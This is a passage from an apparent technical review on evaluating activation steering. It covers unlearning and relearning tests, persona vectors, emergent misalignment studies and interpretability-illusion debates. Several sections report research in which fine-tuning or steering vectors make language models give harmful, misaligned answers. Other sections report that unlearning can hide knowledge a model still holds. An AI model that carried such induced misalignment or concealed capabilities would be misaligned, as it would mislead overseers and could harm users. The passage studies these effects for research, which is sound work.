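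| Model | CKA with retrained models | Runs that recovered | Epochs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.800 | 7 of 10 | 44–48 |
| POUR-D | 0.630 | 2 of 3 | 15–16 |
| SSD | 0.603 | 3 of 3 | 25–35 |
| SCRUB | 0.517 | 3 of 3 | 4–5 |
| Amnesiac | 0.087 | 0 of 3 | Not reached |

Most of the retrained models recovered too, so recovery by itself doesn't show that anything was left. Speed is better evidence, and models from three of the four unlearning methods recovered faster than the retrained models. SCRUB's result is hard to interpret because its accuracy on all the other classes had dropped to 0% by then.

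Closeness to the retrained models did not predict how well the suppression lasted. POUR-D was the closest of the four unlearned models, but it recovered faster than SSD in the runs that succeeded. Amnesiac was by far the furthest and never recovered within the test. Four methods with three runs each provide only weak evidence about unlearning in general, but they show that a better match need not mean more thorough removal.

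Reisizadeh and colleagues found that fine-tuning language models for 75 steps on a small part of the forgotten material brought back much of what earlier methods had suppressed. They then trained a model against their own decoders to make the material harder to decode from its hidden states. Compared with a method designed to resist relearning, this reduced the amount of recovered knowledge by 19% and of recovered verbatim text by 61%. The smaller effect on knowledge suggests that some of it remained in a form the decoders could not detect.

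Forgotten content can return even when the new training data are unrelated to it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports this for language models, and Gao and colleagues cite similar findings for image generators. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) offers one explanation. It describes neurons that learn during unlearning to suppress the display of knowledge that stays in the model. Further training could then expose the knowledge again by disturbing those neurons. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found a matching pattern in small networks whose weights researchers can read directly. When a concept returned after unrelated fine-tuning, the weights had mostly moved back along the path they took during erasure.

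A steering vector leaves the original weights unchanged, so the concept can return as soon as someone removes the vector. The retraining test is informative when the edit is part of the weights. Gaintseva and colleagues show that one can build MidSteer's edit into a model's existing weight matrices, so researchers could fine-tune that model and measure how quickly the concept returns.

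## Controlling a persona

In persona control, researchers edit a model's hidden states so that it shows a chosen character or trait, such as sycophancy or malice. The argument that matching hidden states show successful steering should be strongest here, because a sentence in the prompt is often enough to make the model play the persona. Researchers can then compare the steered model with the same model prompted to behave as intended.

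### Persona vectors and their references

*Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to compute and test a persona vector, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. The model answers 20 questions under each prompt in five pairs of system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation). One prompt in each pair asks for a trait and the other asks for its absence. The persona vector is the difference between the mean hidden states over the answer tokens in these two conditions. Another language model then scores steered answers to 20 new questions for the trait and for coherence, each from 0 to 100.

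The coherence score matters because other tests can miss damage from steering. In Izawa and colleagues' experiments, strong steering made the text incoherent, but the score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, changed by less than 0.5% for every persona except hallucination.

The steered model's hidden states can be compared with those of a prompted model or a fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned model is the weaker reference because, unlike the prompted one, it has different weights and may process the same states differently. For example, if fine-tuning changed only the layers from 17 onwards, the original and fine-tuned models would have identical states at layer 16 for every input, even though the original shows no trace of the persona. Even when fine-tuning changes all the layers, part of the persona can lie in how later layers respond to a state, and no comparison of states will reveal that part.

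### Imitating a prompted model

Heyman and Vandeputte tested their prompt-imitating edits on personas, training only on prompted answers that were coherent and showed the trait. The edit whose strength varies by token is

h′ = h + αλ(h)z, with λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

where training chooses the direction z, the weights w and the offset b. The function λ reads each token's state and decides how far to move it, so some tokens can stay where they are.

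Their two training objectives are MSE (mean squared error), which matches the prompted states, and LL (log-likelihood), which makes the prompted answer as probable as possible.

The table shows how strongly answers to new questions expressed each trait, averaged over the three traits of malice, sycophancy and hallucination. Heyman and Vandeputte adjusted α until the steered text was as coherent as the prompted text. The one-layer edits act only on the answer tokens, while the all-layer edits also act on the question tokens.

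| Edit | Training objective | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | None | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Constant vector, one layer | Likelihood | 43.8 | 42.9 | 52.3 |
| Constant vector, one layer | Matching | 55.2 | 51.1 | 50.5 |
| Varying strength, one layer | Likelihood | 49.8 | 44.5 | 58.1 |
| Varying strength, one layer | Matching | 71.2 | 76.5 | 61.5 |
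| Varying strength, all layers | Likelihood | 94.4 | 82.3 | 65.7 |
| Varying strength, all layers | Matching | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | None | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Matching scores higher than likelihood in seven of the nine comparisons. The largest gap is on Llama-3.1-8B, where the one-layer edit with varying strength scores 76.5 with matching and 44.5 with likelihood. These results are good evidence that imitating the prompted states helps control a persona.

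The size of the gap depends on how coherent the text has to be. At a coherence score of 80, a lower standard than the prompted model's, the same two edits score 99.1 and 97.4. Both can produce the persona, but the edit trained on likelihood damages the text more. Matching seems mainly to add fluency here.

The ranking reverses for instructions about format, such as answering without commas. All four models tested followed these instructions more often with the one-layer edit trained on likelihood than with matching (62.7% against 22.3% of the time in Mistral-7B). For several of these instructions, the matching error barely fell during training, which suggests that the prompt's effect does not lie along a single direction. Matching helps when the edit is flexible enough to reproduce the prompt's effect on the hidden states.

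### Imitation and mechanism

In the imitation experiments, Heyman and Vandeputte also measured how much each layer adds to the prompt's effect. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, the layer usually chosen for steering was the last one with a large contribution, or the one just after it. So the edit acts at about the point where the prompt has had most of its effect. But the best one-layer edit on Llama-3.1-8B scores 76.5 while the prompt scores 95.7, so either the prompt still contributes at later layers or its effect extends beyond one direction.

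They also measured how closely each method reproduces the prompt's effect on the hidden states, using prompted answers to new questions. Without steering, the error is 1. From layer 10 onwards in Llama-3.2-3B, the all-layer edit trained by matching had a smaller error for sycophancy than another prompt asking for the same trait.

An edit that reproduces only what the sycophancy prompts share would be expected to be closer to each prompt than the prompts are to each other. Suppose each prompt's effect is the sum of a part that all the prompts share and a part specific to its wording, and that the wording-specific parts have squared length s² and are uncorrelated between prompts. The average squared distance between two prompts' effects is then 2s², while the squared distance from the shared part to each prompt's effect is s². The result therefore suggests that the edit reproduces the shared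 part. But that part includes everything the prompts have in common, which may include a warmer tone as well as sycophancy.

The small error is also partly a result of training, which minimized the distance at every layer. The edits trained on likelihood are more informative, because nothing pushed their hidden states towards the prompted ones. At the edited layer, the one-layer edits had errors above 1, which means the steered states were further from the prompted states than the unsteered states were. In later layers, the error fell below 1. By layer 26, even a constant vector had begun to produce the prompt's pattern of strong changes at some tokens and weak changes at others.

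Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that the model partly returns to its normal way of processing the trait. That would be evidence that steering works as intended, since the later layers would be turning an unnatural edit into something like the prompt's effect. However, training on the prompted answer also rewards similar next-token probabilities, which constrain the states near the output. The states could converge in the last few layers for that reason alone, so convergence in the middle layers would be stronger evidence.

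Two all-layer methods, one with constant and one with varying strength, came close to the prompted states from the early middle layers on, but their learned vectors at the same layer had little in common. Heyman and Vandeputte conclude that different edits can lead to faithful states, and that a vector need not reflect what the prompt does at its layer. To study the prompt's mechanism, they recommend replacing its effect at one layer at a time while the prompt continues to act on all the others. That test would show whether the edit can reproduce the prompt's effect at that layer.

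### What else the reference states carry

A match between the steered model's hidden states and a prompted model's hidden states supports a claim about the persona only if the prompted model's states encode the persona and little else. How much else they encode depends on the text and tokens they come from.

Ye, Ran and colleagues (*Where Steering Signals Come From*, 2026) kept the steering procedure fixed and changed only the source of the vector. To make a model use many emojis, they took the vector from one of three texts: the instruction with a question, the same text followed by an emoji-heavy answer, or the answer alone. They used either the hidden state of the last token or the mean over all tokens. The table shows the share of readable outputs with the desired behaviour, averaged over three models.

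| Source text | Last token | Mean over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Instruction, question and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer alone | 21.6% | 19.8% |

Hidden states from the answer alone yield the weakest steering vectors, although the answer shows the behaviour most plainly. The best vectors come from the last token before the answer, where the behaviour has yet to appear. Ye and colleagues infer that steering works best with states in which the model is about to produce the behaviour, and less well with states that reflect behaviour it has already produced. The usual method for building persona vectors is closest to averaging the states over the instruction, question and answer, which ranked second overall and first in Qwen.

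These figures average personas and styles with three other kinds of target: mentioning a given object, refusing, and writing nonsense. Ye and colleagues note that Chen and colleagues reached a different conclusion when they examined the choice of source text for a few persona traits. The scores are also probably too high, because they come from the best of many layers and strengths. When Ye and colleagues chose the layer and strength on separate questions, the last token before the answer still gave better results than the answer alone.

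A distance measured on the wrong tokens would rank a worse steering vector above a better one. If the reference is the hidden states of emoji-heavy answers, adding the difference-of-means vector from those answers with α = 1 reproduces the mean of those states exactly, but vectors taken from answers give the least control. A vector taken from the last token before the answer could steer much better and still leave the states further from this reference.

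Ye and colleagues also tested why vectors built from answers work. They used the last-token states to compute a direction that should represent the upcoming behaviour, then removed it from those vectors. For vectors built from the instruction, question and answer, success fell from 52.7% to 33.4% in Qwen and from 52.1% to 30.5% in Gemma. Much of these vectors' effect therefore came from a component that can be found before any answer exists.

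Even the better states contain much besides the target behaviour. Ye and colleagues compared the last-token state of a full prompt, which included an instruction and demonstrations, with the last-token state of only the question and the opening words of the answer at its end. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.82 in Qwen, 0.77 in Gemma and 0.55 in Llama. In Qwen and Gemma, most of the full prompt's state evidently reflects the question and the opening words.

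Subtracting the state of the last part removes this shared content. For simple averaged vectors, this raised success rates above those with ordinary contrasting examples, from 60% to 86% in Gemma, from 35% to 55% in Llama and from 58% to 73% in Qwen. Such close pairing would also help a distance measurement, because a comparison between pooled sets of prompts includes differences between their questions.

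### Telling a persona from a style

Tone and vocabulary often change along with a persona. Izawa and colleagues traced persona vectors to three attention heads (components that carry information from one token to another) in a single layer of each model they studied. In each model, the same three heads contributed most to the vectors for all six personas, which ranged from malice to humour. They call these style modulation heads because the heads mostly affect manner and have little effect on facts. A persona vector may therefore work partly through a mechanism that changes the model's manner in general.

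*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or reckless medical advice, starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Nadaf asked whether Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any such fine-tuning, already has a representation of a reckless author that the fine-tuning could draw on.

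The model writes one answer under a neutral prompt, then reads it twice, once with a system prompt describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once with one describing the writer as carefully cautious. The answer tokens are identical both times, so the difference between the hidden states can't come from what the answer says. Nadaf built comparison sets the same way for style, such as formal against casual, and for topic.

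One measure of the distance between the two sides of each contrast was 1.65 for persona, 1.62 for style, 0.41 for topic and 0.05 for a random contrast. With only this measure, a researcher could confirm that persona contrasts change the hidden states but could not distinguish them from style contrasts. Nadaf's record lists the values as stored and never recomputed, which is another reason not to interpret the 0.03 difference between persona and style.

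To tell persona and style apart, Nadaf asked how much of one lies inside the other. For each kind of contrast, the study collects the main directions of change in medicine, finance, sport and code, and combines them into a shared subspace of eight dimensions. The overlap between two such subspaces is

X = ‖U_pᵀU_s‖² / 8

where the columns of U_p and U_s are perpendicular unit directions that span the persona and style subspaces, and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. X is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. The result was 0.182 for style and 0.097 for topic, against about 0.0016 for random subspaces. Both values are below the limit of 0.30 that Nadaf had set in advance, so the study treats persona as distinct from style, with a stylistic component.

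The 82% outside the style subspace is an average over eight directions, so it may not hold for a single steering vector. An X of 0.182 means that the squared cosines between the subspaces add up to 8 × 0.182 = 1.46. Nadaf reports that only the first one or two of the eight cosines are appreciable, so these must be large, and at least one persona direction must lie mostly within the style subspace.

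The directions also differ in importance. Within each domain, the leading direction accounts for 43% to 50% of the total squared differences in the persona contrasts (a stable rank, the inverse of that share, of between 2.0 and 2.3). If this is the direction that persona shares with style, style would make up far more than 18% of a vector built from these contrasts. Nadaf cautions that other prompts for persona or style could shift the boundary between the two.

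The interventions are stronger evidence that the persona subspace matters. Adding it to the states of the untouched model raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 45.4% at the highest strength in the planned range, while a random vector of the same length had no effect. Projecting the subspace out of the states throughout fine-tuning reduced the share from 27.7% to 0%, while projecting out a random subspace left it at 27.5%. But the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour, so the projection may have removed its ability to represent any bad character. The random controls rule out a general disturbance as the cause, but they don't rule out an effect of style. Testing for that would require adding an equally long vector from the style contrasts.

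### Fine-tuned models as references

In the same study, the subspace derived from prompts accounted for only part of a fine-tuned persona. When Nadaf removed it from an already misaligned model as it wrote its answers, misalignment fell by 36%. The remaining misalignment may depend on other directions, or the removal may have been too weak at that stage. In either case, a match with the prompted model does not establish a match with the fine-tuned one.

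In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 6,000 programming requests, and averaged the differences between their hidden states over the prompt tokens. They used these averages as steering vectors, adding them to the original model's hidden states at selected layers, both while it read a prompt and during the first tokens of its answer.

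The steered model gave harmful answers in all 16 categories of two safety benchmarks, so the vector reproduced the spread of misalignment from code to unrelated subjects. But compared with the fine-tuned model, the steered model was misaligned more often in eight of the categories, included less stray code in its harmful answers, and answered some requests that the fine-tuned model refused.

Cao and colleagues used a steering strength of α = 3 in their main experiments, which makes a close match unlikely. On the prompts that supplied the vector v, the original model's mean without steering lies at a distance of ‖v‖ from the fine-tuned model's mean. If the edit acts at one layer, α = 1 reduces that distance to zero, while α = 3 moves the mean past the fine-tuned model's, to a distance of ‖3v − v‖ = 2‖v‖. The edit induces the behaviour even though it doubles the distance between the means.

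There is also no single fine-tuned persona to match. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, compared persona directions from models fine-tuned on different kinds of harmful data. Directions from the same kind of data had similarity scores of 0.75 to 0.84. Across different kinds, the most similar pair scored 0.18 to 0.30 and the weakly similar pairs 0.03 to 0.12. Nadaf found much closer agreement, with a score of 0.90 for three models trained on medical, financial and sporting advice, compared with 0.11 for random weight changes. The two studies used different model sizes, fine-tuning methods and measures, which may explain much of the disagreement. Still, a steered state close to one fine-tuned reference could be far from another with the same persona.

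### Controls for a persona claim

To show that steering has produced a particular persona in the hidden states, researchers need references that differ from the persona condition only in the persona.

To control for style, researchers can write a comparison prompt that asks for the manner without the trait. For a sycophancy vector, this prompt could ask for warm and enthusiastic answers that still correct the user's mistakes. If the steered states are as close to the states from this prompt as they are to those from a sycophantic prompt, the match with the sycophantic prompt is evidence of warmth but little evidence of sycophancy.

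A 60-word system prompt may change the hidden states partly because it is long, so the neutral prompt should be as long as the persona prompt. Nadaf matched the lengths of the reckless and cautious writer descriptions and recorded the remaining difference in prompt length. Answers under a persona prompt can also be longer than neutral ones, which changes the mix of tokens in a pooled set. Running the same answer through the model under both prompts removes differences in answer length and wording.

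Matched answers also help when the outcome is a probability. Nadaf compared the probabilities the model assigned to misaligned and aligned answers, and chose pairs of similar length because log-probabilities add up over tokens. Both answers in a pair came from the same group of fine-tuned models. If the aligned answers had come from the original model, a change in the relative probabilities could have reflected only a shift toward the fine-tuned models' writing style.

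Researchers should measure the distance with questions and a persona prompt that they didn't use to fit the vector. A vector fitted to five sycophancy prompts may reproduce something peculiar to those five, so the reference should come from a sixth prompt, written independently. Researchers should also choose the layer and strength on a separate set of questions, because a search over many settings can find a close match by luck.

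Researchers can test whether the match is specific to the intended persona by comparing the steered model with other personas too. Suppose they steer a model towards sycophancy and measure how much of the initial gap remains for each reference, as a share of that gap. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Reference | Specific edit | Unspecific edit |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy prompt, new wording | 20% | 20% |
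| Warm but honest prompt | 75% | 25% |
| Humour prompt | 85% | 35% |
| Neutral prompt of equal length | 95% | 50% |

Both edits look equally good in the first row, but the unspecific edit comes almost as close to warmth and humour. It has therefore probably reproduced the effect that any instruction to adopt a lively manner would have.

Researchers can make the same comparisons for behaviour by adding the warmth and humour vectors, scaled to the same length as the sycophancy vector, and counting how often the model agrees with a false statement. If the warmth vector raises that count as much as the sycophancy vector does, the sycophancy vector may be working through warmth.

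## Other pathways to the same output

A sycophancy vector that works through warmth at least uses something the model normally computes. An edit can also produce the expected output through a pathway that ordinary inputs never activate. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen when researchers swap part of a hidden state between runs. It can happen even in a network whose hidden state has only three numbers.

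### A swap that bypasses the normal route

The network turns an input x into the hidden state x·(1, 0, 1) and outputs the dot product of that state with the weights (0, 2, 1), so its output equals its input. Input 1 gives the state (1, 0, 1) and output 1, and input 3 gives the state (3, 0, 3) and output 3.

Only the third coordinate carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but has an output weight of zero, and the second has the largest weight but is zero for every input.

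Now swap the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 from the run on input 3 into the run on input 1:

1. The coordinate along v is 3/√2 in the run on input 3 and 1/√2 in the run on input 1.
2. The swap adds the difference, 2/√2, times v, which comes to (1, 1, 0).
3. The new state is (2, 1, 1), and the output is 2·1 + 1·1 = 3.

This would count as a complete success in an interchange test, even though the third coordinate, which normally carries the input, is still 1. The swap copied the difference between the inputs from the first coordinate into the second. Swapping either of those coordinates alone would not have changed the output.

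Makelov and colleagues call a subspace causally disconnected if no value placed in it changes the output, as with the first coordinate. They call a subspace dormant if values from natural inputs barely change the output but some other value would, as with the second. A direction that combines the two can look like a variable the model actually uses.

Measuring the distance to the nearest natural state would detect the swap in this network. All natural states lie on the line t·(1, 0, 1), and the nearest one to (2, 1, 1) is (1.5, 0, 1.5), at a distance of 1.22. A wrong edit that produces output 3 cannot land on that line, because (3, 0, 3) is the only natural state with that output.

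A site distance can miss a wrong edit when natural inputs vary in more than one way. Suppose the state is (x, s), where x and s are independent properties of the input, and the output is x + s. An edit meant to change x could instead change (1, 0) to (1, 2). This gives the output 3 and leaves x unchanged, yet (1, 2) is a natural state for some other input. A distance between sets would still show that x has the wrong mean. To pass this test too, a wrong edit must either swap states between inputs, like the edit that reversed every sentence's tense, or make a change too small for the distance to detect, in a direction to which later layers are very sensitive.

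### The same pattern in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. If a sentence introduces Mary and John and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model adds "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record at the last token whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this to copy the other name.

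The MLP of layer 8, which processes each token separately, lies between these heads. It expands the token's 768 numbers to 3,072 and then multiplies them by a matrix that reduces them to 768 again. At least 2,304 dimensions of the expanded space are therefore causally disconnected, meaning that changes along them don't affect the MLP's output. The earlier research had found no significant contribution from this MLP, so it was a good place to look for a false positive.

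The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find one direction in the MLP's 3,072 numbers and another in the residual stream. The table shows the percentage of the log-odds in favour of the right name that each swap removed. The swaps were meant to make the model prefer the wrong name, and a value above 100% means that it did so on average.

| What the swap replaces | Log-odds removed | Predictions flipped |
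|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Learned MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Learned residual direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect without a part that cannot itself affect the output. Replacing the whole MLP activation, which transfers everything the MLP computed, slightly strengthened the right answer. The residual direction passed the same checks. Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is less prone to the problem, because no skip connection can carry a signal around an edit there. That is somewhat reassuring for activation steering, which usually edits the residual stream.

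### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that these directions should not be called illusions. They agree that the geometry will be common, but consider it a fact about how networks represent things that good methods should be able to discover.

Their technical objection is that the test for illusions also rejects a correct direction. In the three-number network, the obviously correct direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping from input 3 into input 1 along the remainder alone raises the output from 1 to 1.4 instead of 3, which is 20% of the full effect.

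That figure depends on the length of the vector. The remainder has length 0.45, but a swap along a direction requires a vector of length 1. Rescaling it to length 1 gives an output of 3, so none of the effect is lost. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would increase the loss, but in this calculation it eliminates the loss.

Rescaling doesn't make the test useful in this network, though. The output depends on only one direction, (0, 2, 1), so removing the disconnected part of either (0, 0, 1) or (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves a multiple of that direction, and both pass the test. The test can separate good directions from bad ones only where the next step depends on many directions, as in GPT-2.

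Wu and colleagues also stress that linear algebra has no preferred axes. Makelov and colleagues had conceded this for their example, where rotating the hidden layer gives (1, 1, 0)/√2 the role of the correct direction. But they point out that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream, which are separate components.

Wu and colleagues' remaining objections concern the evidence. GPT-2 gets about 92% of the name problems right, so they interpret a flip rate of 4.2% as a failure to find anything. They note that the log-odds can fall by half when a probability moves from 0.505 to 0.5025, without changing the prediction. Makelov and colleagues prefer the log-odds because several components usually contribute to an answer, and three shifts of this size would change the answer.

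A second experiment, on factual recall, seems more vulnerable. Makelov and colleagues learned a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only return the other prompt's answer.

Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the conference version, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). That version keeps the central claim but adds that the effect is strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. It recommends searching in bottlenecks such as the residual stream and checking more than the output. The overfitting objection has less force against the name experiment, where Makelov and colleagues scored the directions on held-out prompts. They also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and still found a direction with an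 even stronger effect. Such a direction is hard to see as a variable that the trained MLP computes.

Activation steering is intended to work by setting the representation the model ordinarily uses. An edit that works through structure no input activates does not work as intended, even if that structure is real and interesting. It therefore matters little for activation steering whether the effect is called an "illusion".

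### Harmless and harmful departures

Grant and colleagues show that common interventions tend to move hidden states outside their natural distribution, and that this need not be a problem. Dormant directions would matter less if edited states always stayed within that distribution.

A simple version of their proof uses natural states that fill a disc of radius 1. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. The same eventually happens for a natural region of any shape except a box aligned with the coordinates.

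For real models, the evidence is that edited states showed a larger earth mover's distance in all three kinds of edit tested: mean-difference edits, DAS, and sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a hidden state from a small number of learned features.

Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless if it lies in the behavioural null-space, where it leaves the output unchanged. They give the example of a coordinate that affects later layers only through its sign. If its natural values are near −1 and 1, setting it to 5 takes the state far from any natural state but has the same effect as setting it to 1.

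They call a departure pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway or causes a change in behaviour that the experiment doesn't test for. The same departure can be harmless for one claim about the model and pernicious for another.

The three-number network shows that a distance separates the two kinds poorly. Each swap in the table takes a direction from the run on input 3 and puts it into the run on input 1.

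| Swapped direction | New state | Output | Distance from (3, 0, 3) | Distance from nearest natural state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 2.83 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 1)/√2 | (3, 0, 3) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 3) | 3 | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (2, 1, 1) | 3 | 2.45 | 1.22 |

Swapping (0, 0, 1) uses the normal route and departs only in the first coordinate, which doesn't affect the output. Swapping (1, 1, 0)/√2 uses the dormant route, yet it ends up closer to the natural states. The paired distance ranks the two swaps correctly, but both leave most of the original distance of 2.83.

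Grant and colleagues propose reducing the departures with a Counterfactual Latent loss, which rewards closeness to natural states that have the variable values the swap should produce. In a synthetic classification task, they used a modified version that counts only departures along the dimensions that carry the variables. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, they added the original loss as a penalty during DAS training, which reduced the departures without lowering the accuracy of the swaps.

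In the three-number network, the unmodified penalty would favour (1, 0, 1)/√2, which reproduces (3, 0, 3) exactly. It would rule out the dormant route but also penalize (0, 0, 1) for a difference that has no effect. The method also requires researchers to know which natural states have the right variable values, which is easy in a synthetic task but much harder for a trait such as honesty. Grant and colleagues present the loss as a first step.

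### When part of a state does more than the whole

Another warning sign is an edit whose effect is too large. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) starts from published results in which swapping one learned direction changes the output more than swapping the whole hidden state. On CausalGym, a benchmark of grammatical tasks, the median DAS score is two to three times the whole-state score. Researchers often take a larger effect as a sign that they have isolated the concept more cleanly.

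The calculation behind the excess is short. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base states, and w the gradient of the output with respect to the state. To first order, swapping a unit direction d changes the output by

e(d) = (w·d)(d·Δ)

Over a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to w·Δ, the effect of swapping the whole state. One part can therefore exceed the whole only if the other parts push the output back. The largest effect that a single direction can have is

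e_max = ½(w·Δ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖)

and the direction that achieves it lies halfway between w and Δ.

In the three-number network, w = (0, 2, 1) and Δ = (2, 0, 2). Swapping the whole state raises the output by 2, but swapping along the best single direction raises it by ½(2 + 6.32) = 4.16. The output becomes 5.16, while the input that supplied the direction gives 3. The extra effect comes from the second coordinate, which the single-direction swap raises to 1.26 and which no input changes.

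If θ is the angle between w and Δ, the best direction has ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the corresponding average angle at the last hidden state, in tasks with two possible answers. The median was 79.7°, which gives a factor of 3.3.

Whether a method finds such a direction depends on its training objective. Cross-entropy, the usual objective for DAS, keeps rewarding a higher probability for the source run's answer even after the effect exceeds that of the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared cross-entropy with a squared error with target T, the change in log-odds when the whole input is replaced. They also tested the objective of Concept DAS, which matches the next-token probabilities of the source run.

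| Training objective | Median effect at the last hidden state | Sites with an effect where the whole state had none |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.64–3.00 T, depending on the model | 4,300 of 4,630 |
| Squared error aimed at T | Within 3.0% of T | 4,354 of 4,630 |
| Matching output probabilities | 0.91–1.06 T, depending on the model | 3,720 of 4,630 |

Matching the output distribution removes most of the excess at the last hidden state, where swapping the whole state has exactly the effect T, but it doesn't solve the problem inside the network. The last column covers sites where swapping the whole state had no significant positive effect, even in combination with another part of the sentence. Matching output probabilities still produced a direction with an effect at 80% of these sites, though for cross-entropy most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04 T. Its target is the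 source run's output at every site, including sites that contribute nothing to that output.

Training with a squared-error loss that targeted the effect of swapping the whole state at each site came close to that effect. The difference of means, which needs no training, also came close, which is encouraging for the most common steering method. However, Tanyel and Ayvaz tested swaps in base models, and their figures may not apply to vectors that researchers add at a chosen strength.

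A more innocent explanation for the excess is that the whole state may carry a second feature that pulls the output back, in which case a direction without that feature would be cleaner. In CausalGym's agreement tasks, for example, the two sentences can differ in noun as well as in grammatical number, as with "senators" and "minister". Tanyel and Ayvaz built pairs that differed only in number, and cross-entropy DAS still exceeded T in all 84 combinations of model and task.

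Much of the excess inside the network comes through attention. One test used a film review ending "I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is" and edited the state at the verb in layer 10 of a small Qwen model. Swapping the whole state moved the answer by 0.09 T, while swapping only the learned direction moved it by 0.86 T. When all later attention weights were fixed at their unedited values, swapping the learned direction also moved the answer by only 0.09 T. The learned-direction swap therefore worked mainly by making later tokens attend more to the verb, which the source run's whole state did not do.

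An effect larger than that of the whole state shows that the edited state differs from the source state in a way that affects the later layers, since an exact copy would have the same effect as the whole state. The absence of such an excess proves little, because the swap along (1, 1, 0)/√2 raises the output by 2, just as the whole state does, and comparing effect sizes would not flag it. An excess also doesn't prove that a direction is wrong. The residual direction that Makelov and colleagues validated in GPT-2 removed 140.7% of the log-odds, compared with 123.6% for the whole residual stream.

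### Many vectors with the same effect

Swaps take their values from a real run, whereas researchers can add any steering vector they like. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that researchers can never use the output to identify one of these vectors as the model's own direction for a concept.

They make three assumptions:

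- The model is differentiable almost everywhere, so a linear approximation works for small edits.
- The prompts are varied enough for different values of a trait to produce distinguishable hidden states.
- Steering can change the output at all.

In the linear approximation, adding αv to the state changes the output scores by αJv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the state. If Jv₀ = 0 for some nonzero v₀, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ have the same effect on the scores at every strength α. The same holds for any multiple of v₀, so there are infinitely many vectors that no test of the output can distinguish.

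In the three-number network, (0, 0, 2), (0, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 2) all raise the output by 2. They differ only by combinations of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, −2), which don't change the output.

The argument is sound if a suitable v₀ exists, but a language model may not have one. J has many more rows than columns, because the vocabulary is larger than the hidden state, so it may have no exact null directions. J also changes with the prompt, and v₀ would have to be null for every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on directions that have almost no effect.

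Venkatesh and Kurapath use the variation of natural states to estimate how many directions have no effect on the output. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, about 60 of 4,096 dimensions accounted for nearly all of the variation, and they treat the rest as inert. But a direction can strongly affect the output even if natural states don't vary along it. In the three-number network, for example, the second coordinate never varies but has the largest output weight. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify that the directions without natural variation are the same as the directions that don't affect the output.

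The main experiment covers five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in Llama and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Classifiers scored each trait in texts steered with the vector v and in texts steered with v plus a random perpendicular vector of length 1. The average difference was 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below the study's limit of 0.2 for a negligible effect. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because v is a plain difference of means and may be much longer than 1, which would make the random vector a small change by comparison.

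A second test made the perpendicular vector as long as v and measured how much adding it changed the next-token scores. The change was between 54% and 105% of the change caused by v, whereas an inert vector would have caused a change close to zero. The model's predictions were therefore clearly different, even though a classifier may have rated the texts as equally formal.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize that adding the perpendicular vector changed the scores only 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as replacing v with a random vector of the same length. Geometry explains much of that gap. Replacing v with a nearly perpendicular vector of equal length moves the state √2 times as far as adding such a vector, so one would expect a ratio of about 0.71 even if the scores were equally sensitive to every direction. The ratios for Qwen, 0.67 to 0.73, are close to that value.

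The experiments suggest that many different vectors can have similar effects on a trait score, as Braun also found, but that they affect the model's internals differently.

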